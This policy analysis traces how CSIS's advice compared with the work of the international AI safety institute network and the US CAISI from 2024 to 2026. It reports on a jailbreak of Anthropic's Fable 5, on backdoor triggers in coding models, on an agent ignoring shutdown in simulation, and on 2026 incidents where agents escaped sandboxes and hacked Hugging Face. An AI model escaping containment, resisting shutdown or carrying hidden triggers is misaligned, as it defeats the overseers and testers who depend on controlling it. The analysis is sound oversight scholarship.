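In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement, which UK AISI summarized in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that evaluators should state their purpose before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, give estimates of uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. The members had not agreed on what evaluators should keep secret or on how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it. The members planned to meet again at the India AI Impact Summit that month.

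The network's most recent known meeting was in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference. It coincided with the release of the network's first full guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The document is for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks that a program or another model can grade.

The document addresses several problems from the joint tests. It says evaluators should always grade different models by the same criteria, but whether to give them the same prompts depends on the purpose of the test. The prompt must stay the same if evaluators want to find out whether it works better for one model, but each model may need its own prompt if they want to find the most it can do. On this advice, neither the American nor the British institute was wrong about SQuAD2.0, but they should have agreed on a purpose before comparing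 scores. The document also says evaluators should check automatic grading against human judgments on a representative sample, which would help expose errors like those of the AI judge in Japanese.

NAAIMES left out red-teaming, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also gave no advice on interpreting results. So 20 months after the first meeting, the network had no common guidance on red-teaming, one of the terms Allen and Adamson most wanted it to define. It also had none on testing how models tend to behave, which alignment testing depends on heavily. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) said members would work on further guidance, especially on agents.

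American influence is easier to see in this document than in the 2025 tests. The document builds on NIST's draft guidance for benchmark evaluations and repeatedly refers readers to it. Allen and Adamson had also hoped that the network would help shape Europe's rules for developers. The document cites requirements that were already in the EU's code of practice, so citing them is not evidence that the network influenced them.

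### CSIS's recommendations and the results

The ratings below compare the nine recommendations with what the network had made public by early October 2026. The section on the October 2024 report gives the reasons for each recommendation.

| CSIS recommendation | Outcome | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a few projects, then develop common test methods | Three working tracks; guidance on automated tests, none on red-teaming | Partly done |
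| Publish the mission, research agenda and working methods | Mission statement and synthetic-content agenda in 2024; San Francisco fact sheet left governance for discussion | Partly done |
| Use the November meeting and the Paris summit as deadlines | Results of a joint test ready for each | Done |
| Meet regularly, perhaps every six months, and start research exchanges | Meetings in November 2024, July and December 2025 and July 2026; no staff exchange program announced | Partly done |
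| Divide work by comparative advantage, without fixed roles | Singapore led on languages and Britain on cyber; members graded languages they knew | Done |
| Keep using the AI summits | Joint test presented in Paris; meeting planned for India | Done |
| Give members influence in proportion to their contributions, with the US and Britain in the lead | US chair, then British coordinator; no published rule linking influence to contributions | Partly done |
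| Give technical help to other international bodies | Network drew on G7 and OECD work; its help to them is unclear | Unknown |
| Admit more countries if they can contribute | Same ten members; no published entry test | Not done |

A match in this table does not show that CSIS influenced the network. Governments had already announced some of these aims in the Seoul Statement, including joint evaluations and interoperable methods. The American, British and Singaporean institutes began their first joint test in October 2024, and CSIS did not publish its report until 30 October. Other think tanks also gave advice before the San Francisco meeting. Adan and colleagues, for example, suggested that members work on standards and evaluations, and the network worked on both.

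Adoption of the proposals more specific to CSIS, on proportional influence and an entry test, would be better evidence that CSIS shaped the network, but the network has not published a rule for either. The American and British announcements about the network's founding, renaming and guidance do not mention CSIS, and no official is known to have credited it publicly. Officials may still have used CSIS's advice in private, since Allen and Adamson spoke with some of them while writing the report.

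## June 2025: the renaming and how CSIS responded

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would stay in NIST and continue its voluntary testing and standards work, but it would also assess foreign models and oppose foreign regulation of American technology. CSIS discussed the change on its podcast two weeks later and is not known to have published a written response. On 30 July, Allen discussed CAISI's future again in an interview with Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who expressed most of the opinions.

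### The months before the change

In December 2024, CSIS's *The AI Policy Podcast* featured Ben Buchanan, President Biden's special adviser on AI, and the episode description listed the institute among the administration's biggest achievements in AI policy. A month later President Trump revoked Biden's AI executive order on his first day in office. The institute existed partly to support that order, so the repeal left its purpose in doubt.

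In February 2025 news reports said that NIST would dismiss about 500 probationary employees, including some at the AI Safety Institute. The institute was more exposed than older parts of NIST because it was little more than a year old and probationary employees are mostly recent hires. Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025) warned that the layoffs, then unconfirmed, would severely damage the government's research capacity if they went ahead. Frazier's *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (2025) argued that they would probably delay Trump's own goals for AI.

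CSIS covered these events on its podcast. On 14 February, Allen talked about the British institute's new name, the AI Security Institute. The 25 February episode discussed what the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office, was doing to the federal AI workforce. The episode descriptions list topics rather than opinions, and the February description does not mention the US institute.

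### What Lutnick announced

The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* combines a short quotation from Lutnick with a list of six tasks. Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that "these standards" would no longer limit innovators. In his next sentence, he said CAISI would keep commercial AI systems secure to "our national security standards". The following day, Carvão (2025), a technology policy specialist at Harvard Kennedy School, called this language somewhat contradictory.

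The complaint about limits on innovators also fits the institute badly, because the institute had no power over companies. A different Commerce office had handled the requirement to report very large training runs, which came from an executive order that Trump had already revoked by June 2025.

The six tasks are more informative. The table compares them with the functions of a safety institute that Allen and Adamson listed in October 2024.

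| Function | CSIS's account in 2024 | Lutnick's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tests of frontier models with the developers' consent | Kept, through voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators |
| Standards and guidelines | Voluntary guidance for developers | Kept, with an emphasis on the security of AI systems |
| Research and evaluation tools | Research that supports tests and guidance | Partly kept, as evaluation methods and joint research with industry |
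| Consortia and public information | In most members' plans | Not mentioned |
| Influence on other countries | Encouraging them to adopt safety guidelines | Opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and seeking American dominance of standards |
| Innovation at home | On the list, but not a focus for most members | Now a central purpose |
| Foreign models and competition | Not on the list | Added |

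### What stayed

The testing work changed least. CAISI would be the industry's main government contact for testing and joint research, a role close to the one Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum had given the institute. It would seek agreements with outside evaluators as well as developers. The department did not say what would happen to the existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

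CAISI would lead only "unclassified" evaluations. This limit matters because the best argument for a government tester in 2024 was that the government knows things about weapons that companies do not. An unclassified biology test can check whether a model explains published laboratory methods, but it cannot include questions about a secret weakness in a pathogen defense program. The department partly addressed this by telling CAISI to develop methods and run tests with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. How much CAISI could learn about the most dangerous abilities would therefore depend on how well those agencies cooperated.

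The department also told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The institute had already done much of its testing in these areas, so the new emphasis on national security changed its stated purpose more than its tests.

The word "demonstrable" could be a sensible filter or a restrictive one, depending on how CAISI interpreted it. Testers can demonstrate that a model finds a flaw in software by running the attack to see whether it works. They can also demonstrate that an agent ignores a shutdown command in a simulation, but people may reasonably disagree about whether it would do so in ordinary use. If CAISI counted only harms that had already happened, it would miss the dangers that pre-deployment testing is supposed to catch. The three examples followed the words "such as", so CAISI could test for other risks too.

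### What went

When CSIS advertised Allen's July 2024 interview with Elizabeth Kelly, it described the institute as a response to risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. Of these three, Lutnick mentioned only national security in his statement. He used the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

CAISI's list of tasks also omits synthetic content. Kelly had put it first among the risks she described to Allen, and Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reported that her plans in March 2024 had emphasized watermarks, which help people tell synthetic content from real. CAISI could still work on the subject, but with its small budget it was likely to start with the tasks on its list.

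The department's emphasis on security also left a gap, because a model can do harm even when nobody is attacking or misusing it. For example, a hospital's model might recommend the wrong dose. Allen and Adamson's definition of AI safety included such accidents when they involved the most advanced systems, but none of CAISI's six tasks clearly did.

### What the department added

Two of the six tasks concern foreign AI. CAISI would compare the abilities of American and adversary systems, track the adoption of foreign AI and assess the state of international competition. It would also look for security weaknesses and malign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change what a system does. For example, a coding model might write sound software for almost everyone but insert a flaw whenever a request mentions a particular government agency. Ordinary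 tests would probably miss the flaw because testers would not know which words to try.

The department's description of this work includes other "covert, malicious behavior", which is close to what some alignment researchers look for. Both groups need to know whether a model behaves differently when nothing indicates that it is being watched. But the department assigned this search only for adversaries' systems, although an American model could also have a hidden fault, whether planted by a saboteur or created by accident in training.

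CAISI's duty to "enhance" American innovation gave it a greater conflict of interest than the old institute had. Allen and Adamson had argued that government institutes, unlike companies, have no financial interest in the results of their tests. CAISI still had no financial interest, but it now had an official reason to want American models to do well, and it would publish comparisons with their foreign rivals. Those comparisons could still be accurate, but the conflict makes it more important for CAISI to publish its prompts, settings and scoring rules, so that someone with no stake in the outcome can repeat the tests.

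CAISI's international role changed mainly in purpose. Nextgov described the role as new, but the institute had worked abroad from the start and was the first chair of the international network. Allen and Adamson had also wanted to protect American companies from the cost of conflicting foreign rules. They proposed that the United States agree on common measurements with other members, let each government set its own threshold, and earn influence by contributing more than the others. Lutnick's department wanted to oppose the rules themselves and ensure American "dominance" of international standards.

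These aims can clash, because European officials would have less reason to adopt a test method from CAISI if they suspected it was meant to make their rules harder to apply. Still, the department did not tell CAISI to leave the network, and CAISI took part in the directors' meeting in Vancouver the following month.

### A new purpose or a new name?

Outside observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) saw a move from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. They accepted that a security-based approach is well documented and measurable, but thought it could be too narrow. They wanted CAISI to set standards openly, preserve long-term safety research and give academics and the public a real part in its work.

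CSIS's argument is stronger than some of its evidence. CSIS cited OpenAI's March suggestion to remake the institute as a single "front door" to the government, which it interpreted as a preference for speed over scrutiny. But the institute already had much of that role under Biden, and a company can use a single point of contact for careful tests as easily as for quick approvals.

They also analyzed 10,068 public comments on the administration's plans for AI and concluded that the public overwhelmingly put fairness, accountability and safety first. About 94 percent of civil society respondents focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while 41 percent of submissions from the largest technology companies favored accelerating AI. However, the respondents were self-selected and were commenting on AI policy as a whole, so the comments are better evidence of what organized groups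 wanted than of what the public wanted from the institute.

Americans for Responsible Innovation had organized companies' appeals for the institute in 2024. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quoted the group's president, Brad Carson, as saying that the institute's "core mission" would continue under a new name. Carson cited CAISI's work on security weaknesses, model evaluation and the risks of both domestic and foreign models. He said Congress now had to give CAISI enough resources and authority.

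Carson's group had a reason to stress continuity. It wanted money and a legal basis for the center, and Republicans were more likely to support something they saw as their own. MacKenzie traced NIST's work on evaluating frontier AI back to Trump's first term. But Whitford (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *New US AI center reflects change in branding, not role*, written for a trade publication that wasn't campaigning for the center. She thought the renaming would not greatly alter the office's work and attributed it to Republicans' dislike of the word "safety", which they associated with burdensome regulation.

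Both readings are partly right. Voluntary testing of American models for cyber and biological risks continued, as Carson and Whitford expected. But Carvão and his coauthors were right that the reasons for testing had changed, which could affect which projects CAISI chose. A center for standards and innovation would need to find a reason to study accidents that involve no foreign rival, whereas such work is already part of the job of an institute responsible for public safety.

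### What CSIS published

Allen discussed the new name on 18 June with Andrew Schwartz, CSIS's chief communications officer and the podcast's cohost. *AI Safety Institute Rebrand, Congressional Hearing on Export Controls* covers the renaming for about ten minutes, according to its timestamps, before turning to semiconductor export controls. The episode description gives the topic but not their opinions. The list of work CSIS's AI center published between 28 May and 2 July includes no article on the renaming. This doesn't indicate approval or disapproval, since a ten-minute discussion may have seemed enough for an announcement that left most of the testing work in place.

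CSIS published much more about the White House's AI Action Plan, which came out in July with more than 90 proposed actions. CSIS's *Experts React* (2025) collects short comments by its specialists on the plan and on three executive orders that Trump signed on 23 July. The comments cover exports, electricity, workers and scientific research, but not CAISI.

James Lewis, a nonresident senior adviser at CSIS, welcomed the plan because it did not "obsess over potential (and often imaginary) AI risks". This could easily be mistaken for a CSIS position on safety testing, but Lewis was commenting on the whole plan and did not say whether the government should test models. He compared warnings about AI to the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to destroying itself, which he said had put the world minutes from nuclear annihilation for 78 years. The comparison is weak because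 governments spent much of that time trying to prevent a nuclear war, so the lack of one does not show that the danger was imaginary.

Other CSIS experts had taken a different view of such risks. In 2023 Michael Frank had argued on the CSIS website that even a small chance of extinction deserved attention from Congress. In the July 2025 collection Navin Girishankar, who led the department that Lewis advised, praised the plan's ambition but described it as a bet that deregulation would produce "innovation with safety", and he did not say the bet would succeed. He expected problems in five areas, which were trade policy, the supply of workers, the distribution of costs and benefits, export finance and coordination between agencies, and none of the problems concerned model testing.

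### Allen's questions and Kratsios's answers

A week after the plan came out, Allen recalled in CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025) that people in Washington had called the institute everything from the world's most important agency to one that should have closed yesterday. He thought the plan was the administration's clearest statement yet about CAISI's future, and he asked Kratsios what the center would do and why that mattered.

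Kratsios replied that nobody could define safety when the Biden administration created the institute, and that it meant chemical, biological and nuclear dangers to some people and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) to others. He said the institute's purpose had been to evaluate models for "some of these DEI" and related risks.

That is a poor description of what the institute did. Its draft guidance on misuse had explicitly excluded bias and discrimination, and a federal advisory committee had urged it in 2024 to take a wider view of safety. Kratsios had a better case on the definition of safety, since the CSIS report had also acknowledged that people used the term in different ways. Allen did not challenge him and moved on to AI and jobs. He had opened the event by saying that the audience would rather hear from Kratsios than from him, so his silence is weak evidence that he agreed.

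Kratsios then explained what he wanted CAISI to do. He said a common way to test a model for biological risk was to have a biologist try to make it say something dangerous. This gives some answer, but it is slow and depends on the individual biologist. He wanted NIST to find out whether such tests could work on a larger scale and become standard practice in many countries. He called this "the measurement science of models" and thought businesses would find it useful. A financial company, for example, might want evidence that a model would not leak its customers' data.

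Much of this was close to what Allen had argued a year earlier. Allen had wanted countries to measure risk in the same way, and he had used the example of a bank to show how voluntary guidance could influence the market. Like Kelly, Kratsios justified government testing by saying that the government already employs experts on the most dangerous subjects, though he placed much of that work in the Energy Department and its laboratories. Neither Kratsios nor Allen suggested that CSIS had shaped the administration's thinking, and the idea that a measurement agency should work on measurement is obvious enough that the administration could have reached it without a think tank.

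Kratsios differed more from his predecessors on how much weight to give the worst risks. He accused the Biden administration of being obsessed with existential risk and said that evaluating such dangers should not drive AI policy. He called this work a "critically important" job for the federal government, but only one of many in the plan. Allen had raised the subject by asking which chemical, biological and nuclear risks concerned the administration and how it would reduce them, and had mentioned that his own paper on AI and biosecurity would appear the following week.

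They also returned to the computing threshold that Allen had discussed with Kelly. Kratsios considered the limit of 10²⁶ operations arbitrary and said developers had trained more than 33 models above it. Kelly had told Allen in 2024 that most models on the market had used no more than about a tenth that much. If both figures were right, a rule meant for a few exceptional models would have covered dozens within a year. That supports Kelly's preference for looking at what a model can do, although a government could have kept a threshold and raised it over time.

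Allen noted that some American companies had agreed to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and asked how the administration would deal with foreign rules. Kratsios said the EU was forcing companies to accept the code by threatening them with something stricter. He preferred to leave regulation to the agencies that already knew each industry, such as the Food and Drug Administration for medical diagnostics. Neither man mentioned the international network, which Allen and Adamson had recommended nine months earlier as a way to talk directly to the officials writing the European code.

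Allen praised the Action Plan several times, mainly for committing agencies to specific actions, accepting trade-offs and strengthening export control enforcement. He did not say whether he liked CAISI's new name or its new tasks. Near the end, he asked what the administration needed from Congress. Kratsios said the administration had no particular legislative priorities, but that lawmakers now had an opportunity to give the center "statutory cover" for its long-term work. In 2024, Allen and Adamson had reported appeals from companies that wanted the same thing.

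## 2026: pre-release testing expands and CSIS criticizes its terms

On 5 May 2026 NIST announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test their models before release. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to show the government the models most capable of hacking but put other agencies in charge. Aalok Mehta, Allen's successor at CSIS's AI center, and a colleague called the order timid and questioned who would carry it out. Ten days after the signing, the government used compulsory powers to restrict two Anthropic models.

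### Five developers and more than 40 evaluations

The new agreements cover testing before and after release and joint research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements to match Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda. CAISI therefore had agreements with five leading developers, up from the two announced in 2024.

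NIST also said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. If the count starts with the first agreements in August 2024, that is about two a month. Biden's national security memorandum had asked for tests of only two models in 180 days. But NIST did not list the models or say how many of the evaluations took place before release.

CAISI could also test models that are never released to the public. Developers frequently gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, which let testers measure what a model can do as well as how often it refuses requests. Experts from other agencies could join the tests and regularly gave feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes on the national security risks of AI.

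The agreements also support testing in classified environments. In June 2025 the Commerce Department had told CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations, which left it dependent on other agencies for the most sensitive questions about weapons. The new terms make that cooperation easier, but NIST did not say who would lead the classified tests.

Chris Fall had just become the center's director, replacing Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who was reportedly pushed out after four days. Axios gave no reason. Such a short tenure reflected poorly on a center that needs to recruit technical experts and keep the trust of competing companies.

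In 2024, Allen and Adamson had recommended much the same arrangement, in which a government institute would test the most advanced models with their developers' consent. The administration had removed the word "safety" from the institute's name, but by May 2026 the government was closer to this arrangement than it had ever been.

### The road to the June order

The order followed Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April. The company said Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It limited access to a set of trusted partners through a program called Project Glasswing. OpenAI soon offered GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model with similar abilities, to a select group through its own program, Daybreak.

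For a few weeks the administration considered much stricter rules. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models roughly as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The White House instead drafted a voluntary scheme and invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on 21 May, but called off the ceremony at the last minute.

David Sacks, the former White House AI and crypto czar, reportedly persuaded Trump to withdraw the draft by warning that burdensome regulation would slow the United States in its race with China. Michelle Nie described his role in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a copy of the order annotated by researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. The signed order cut the requested period of government access before release from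 up to 90 days to up to 30.

### How the order works

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a process with five steps:

1. The agencies develop classified benchmarks to measure how good AI models are at advanced cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
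3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that definition.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose which partners get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 15 November. It could give the government access from 1 September. If government testers found on 20 September that the model could break into a widely used payment system, they could warn the developer and suggest a delay. The developer could still release it on 1 October. The order states that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory license or permit for new models.

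The threshold depends on what a model can do, as Elizabeth Kelly had preferred in 2024, rather than on how much computation was used to train it. Because the test is secret, a developer needs the third step to find out whether its model is covered. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS pointed out that the order does not settle what happens if the developer and the government disagree about whether it is.

James Sanders, also of CNAS, found the secrecy unusual. Evaluators often keep their test questions private, but they routinely publish methods and results, even on cyber risks. A classified process gives officials more freedom to decide which models to cover, and outsiders have to trust them to use that freedom well. Classification also does little for the common measurement that Allen had wanted, because the ten members of the international network cannot adopt a scale that most of them are not allowed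 to see.

The agencies' roles are easy to confuse, because the order assigns them differently for different tasks.

| Task | Who leads or decides | Who is consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |
| Benchmarks and voluntary access | Treasury, NSA and CISA | White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science and technology assistant, Commerce (through NIST) |
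| Threshold for covered models | Director of the NSA | National Cyber Director, the science and technology assistant, CISA, others from the Department of War |

### Mehta and Williams on the order

Mehta and Lauryn Williams, the deputy director of CSIS's Strategic Technologies Program, responded to the order in CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. In the rest of the title, they wrote that "Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost", referring to people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. They called the order a tentative step in the right direction but thought it showed how much influence technology executives had over the White House.

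They argued that the order might not change how developers dealt with the government in practice. Sharing models was voluntary, and five major developers already had agreements with CAISI. In their view, the order mostly extended existing practice to more agencies.

The text largely supports them. Even other agencies' involvement was not entirely new, since their experts could already take part in CAISI's tests. But the order did add a government threshold for dangerous cyber ability and a formal role for officials in choosing who gets a model early. Its benchmarks are narrower than existing practice because they cover only cyber abilities, while CAISI's agreements cover national security in general, including biological and chemical risks.

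Mehta and Williams also worried that the wrong offices were in charge. They wrote that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Defense and Homeland Security departments, which have much of the government's cyber expertise, had only consulting roles. That is true of the Treasury-led clearinghouse, which they had just been discussing, but Defense, through the NSA, and Homeland Security, through CISA, lead model testing jointly with Treasury.

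CAISI would have been a better example of expertise in a secondary role. The order does not name it, and its parent agency, NIST, is only one of those consulted. Daniel Remler of CNAS called it "a mystery" that a center with CAISI's experience was not at least a joint leader. He also doubted that the NSA should decide which models to cover, because allies might hesitate to adopt American technology vetted by an intelligence agency. Mehta and Williams mentioned CAISI's agreements but did not object to its place in the order.

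NIST's role was still larger than in the draft. Mehta and Williams described the cut from 90 days to 30 as the notable difference between the two versions, but BGR, a lobbying firm, noted in its analysis *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that the signed order also added the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult. This gave CAISI's department only an advisory role in the new system.

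Their complaint about political staff is weaker. Mehta and Williams said the order gave Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, a specific role in the provision on designating covered models, and that this suggested politics would come before technical knowledge. Agencies must consult her, through the National Cyber Director, when they design the benchmarks and the access framework. But the NSA director decides on the threshold, and the chief of staff is not on the separate list of people to consult about it. She could still influence the result informally, as a chief of staff can with most administration decisions.

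Remler even wanted the chief of staff to stay closely involved to settle disputes, since he expected constant friction with three agencies in the lead. A chief of staff is well placed to decide whether Treasury or CISA should contact a company first, but not to judge whether a model can write a working exploit. The order's wording allows that division of labor but does not guarantee it.

CISA may also lack the staff for its leading role. Nie noted that it had lost about a third of its workforce since 2025 and that the administration's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would cut its funding by another $707 million.

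### Would a stricter order have worked better?

Mehta and Williams asked the administration to listen to a wider public and "consider regulatory steps". They said polls showed that Americans doubted AI's benefits and overwhelmingly wanted federal regulation, even if it meant some loss of innovation. They added that AI companies' valuations depend on mass adoption, which public distrust threatens. Allen had made a similar argument about trust and adoption in 2024, but he used it to defend a voluntary institute.

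The polling supports AI regulation in general more than it supports changing this order. Mehta and Williams listed worries including data centers and jobs, which cyber tests of unreleased models will do little to address. They did not say which regulatory steps they had in mind.

A reasonable defense of keeping testing voluntary is that it was already giving testers good access. A law could force a company to hand over a model, but it could less easily force the company's engineers to help testers get the best performance out of it. Agencies can also revise a voluntary framework quickly, whereas a definition written into law could be out of date within a year. If the leading developers were already cooperating, requiring them to do so might mostly have caused delay.

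This defense is fairly persuasive as long as companies want to cooperate. Chilukuri accepted that the voluntary arrangement could work but asked how long it would keep working, since it left national security to the goodwill of a few firms. A developer in a close race could skip the tests when they were most needed. The order also applies only to models that a company plans to release to others. Sanders warned that developers might respond by keeping more models for internal use, which the framework would not cover.

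Caleb Withers, another CNAS researcher, thought companies would pay attention to the framework anyway because the government had other ways to reward or punish them. The Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it declined to make its models available for "all lawful purposes". Within days, the government used a different power against Anthropic.

### The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

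Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. On the evening of 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

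Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw.

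Anthropic disputed how serious this was. It said less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code. It still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and replies, and said this blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

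A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company for not taking a request to fix the problem seriously enough. The outlet's sources also said officials had told Anthropic that the release would be the first test case for the June order. But Anthropic released the models only a week after Trump signed the order, and the agencies had until August to design the framework, so the company had no finished procedure to follow.

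On 26 June the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy officials. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June and wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). He was using the word in a political sense, and he gave no indication that anyone had tested whether the model pursued its users' intentions.

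The public evidence about CAISI's part in this is mainly one sentence from Anthropic, which said CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is not known to have published the results, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in quoting a favorable verdict. Anthropic did not say whether CAISI had tested the old safeguards before the release or only after the directive.

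CAISI's tests do not seem to have caused the restrictions, which Anthropic attributes to a report from another company. The tests of the new classifier may have helped end the restrictions, since they took place during Anthropic's negotiations with the government, but Lutnick did not emphasize them in his public explanation. If CAISI really thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, its opinion either came too late to prevent the directive or did not persuade the officials who issued it.

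This complicates the CSIS critique. Mehta and Williams had doubted that the order would change companies' behavior, and its text supported their doubt. But after the export controls, a developer would be taking a risk if it treated a government invitation as optional. Anthropic promised officials more early access to models and safeguards, and said it would assign technical staff to work with government testers. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and said it undercut global safety and governance. With a clear legal duty to submit a model for testing, Anthropic would at least have known in advance what it had to do.

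The dispute also showed why Allen had argued for common measurements. According to Anthropic, neither companies nor governments had an agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began to draft a scale with four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
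- how easily other people can find the technique

Anthropic's evidence suggests that the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work. An independent tester would need to confirm this finding before a government relied on it, and CAISI was an obvious candidate. Anthropic also went further than the order by asking for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers.

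### More work on the same budget

CAISI took on this larger role with the same funding ceiling as in fiscal 2024 and still without a law authorizing it. The House Science Committee's bill and the separate draft that FedScoop described would each provide that authorization and change the ceiling, but at very different costs.

| Measure | Amount per year | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 funding | up to $10 million | one year | up to $10 million |
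| House Science Committee bill | $20 million | fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $120 million |
| Separate draft bill | $100 million | three years | $300 million |

If one technical expert costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and office costs, the current ceiling would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. At that rate, the committee's bill would pay for 80 people and the more generous draft for 400, if Congress appropriated the full amounts.

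The shortage gives companies another kind of influence. In June Anthropic offered the government a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research, and dedicated teams to work on shared priorities. This could improve the tests, and a center with $10 million would find it hard to refuse. But a tester that relies on a developer's computers and staff is less independent than Allen and Adamson had hoped, even if nobody tries to influence its findings. More public funding would reduce that dependence.

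Mehta and Williams did not discuss CAISI's budget or ask Congress to establish it in law. The following month, however, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, CNAS (2026) made expanding the government's capacity to evaluate risks through CAISI one of four immediate priorities. The others were alignment research, risk management inside AI companies and a better flow of information.

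### CSIS after the summer incidents

In the July breach, OpenAI's agents had escaped from their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them. Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute also announced serious containment failures that summer, according to the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI).

These incidents exposed a gap in the June order. Its framework offers government testers access to a model shortly before its developer shares it with partners, but an agent can escape well before then, during the developer's own tests. Sanders had already pointed to this gap when warning about internal use. Government testers can also fail to contain an agent, as the British institute did. CAISI would therefore need more secure places to run models if it were given more dangerous ones to examine, which is another reason to consider its budget and testing role together.

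In *Out of Bounds*, a commentary published on 24 August, Mehta (2026) blamed the incidents on deep flaws in the leading developers' cybersecurity and in the regulatory structures that oversee AI. In June, he and Williams had mainly asked the administration to pay attention to public opinion and consider regulation. By August he could point to a concrete failure, and he addressed his advice to the US government as a whole.

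On the same day, CSIS and LawAI held an event on containment failures. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, gave the keynote, and Ian Reynolds of Hugging Face explained the technical side. Matt Pearl, who directs CSIS's Strategic Technologies Program, then joined Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI on a panel. The show notes for CSIS's *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures* list incident reporting, technical talent in government and immediate steps the executive branch could take among the topics.

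At least four of the ten podcast episodes that CSIS listed between 9 July and 3 September dealt with agents that had hacked or escaped. The last episode, *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*, covered a six-day investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It also covered a California bill on independent verification organizations, private bodies that would check AI developers' safety. CAISI appears in none of the ten titles. The attention to METR and private verifiers suggests that CSIS was considering a wider range of outside scrutiny than in 2024, when Allen and Adamson wrote mostly about government institutes.

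The center's most detailed advice on regulation that summer came from CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which Mehta and Laura Caroli, a former senior fellow, compared nine approaches to governing frontier models, including six US state bills, the EU's code of practice and a proposal by Anthropic. Their analysis runs through June, before the July breach. Four duties appeared repeatedly: a developer should write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess its models' dangerous abilities and reduce the risks it finds. Caroli and Mehta thought a federal law should build on these state experiments.

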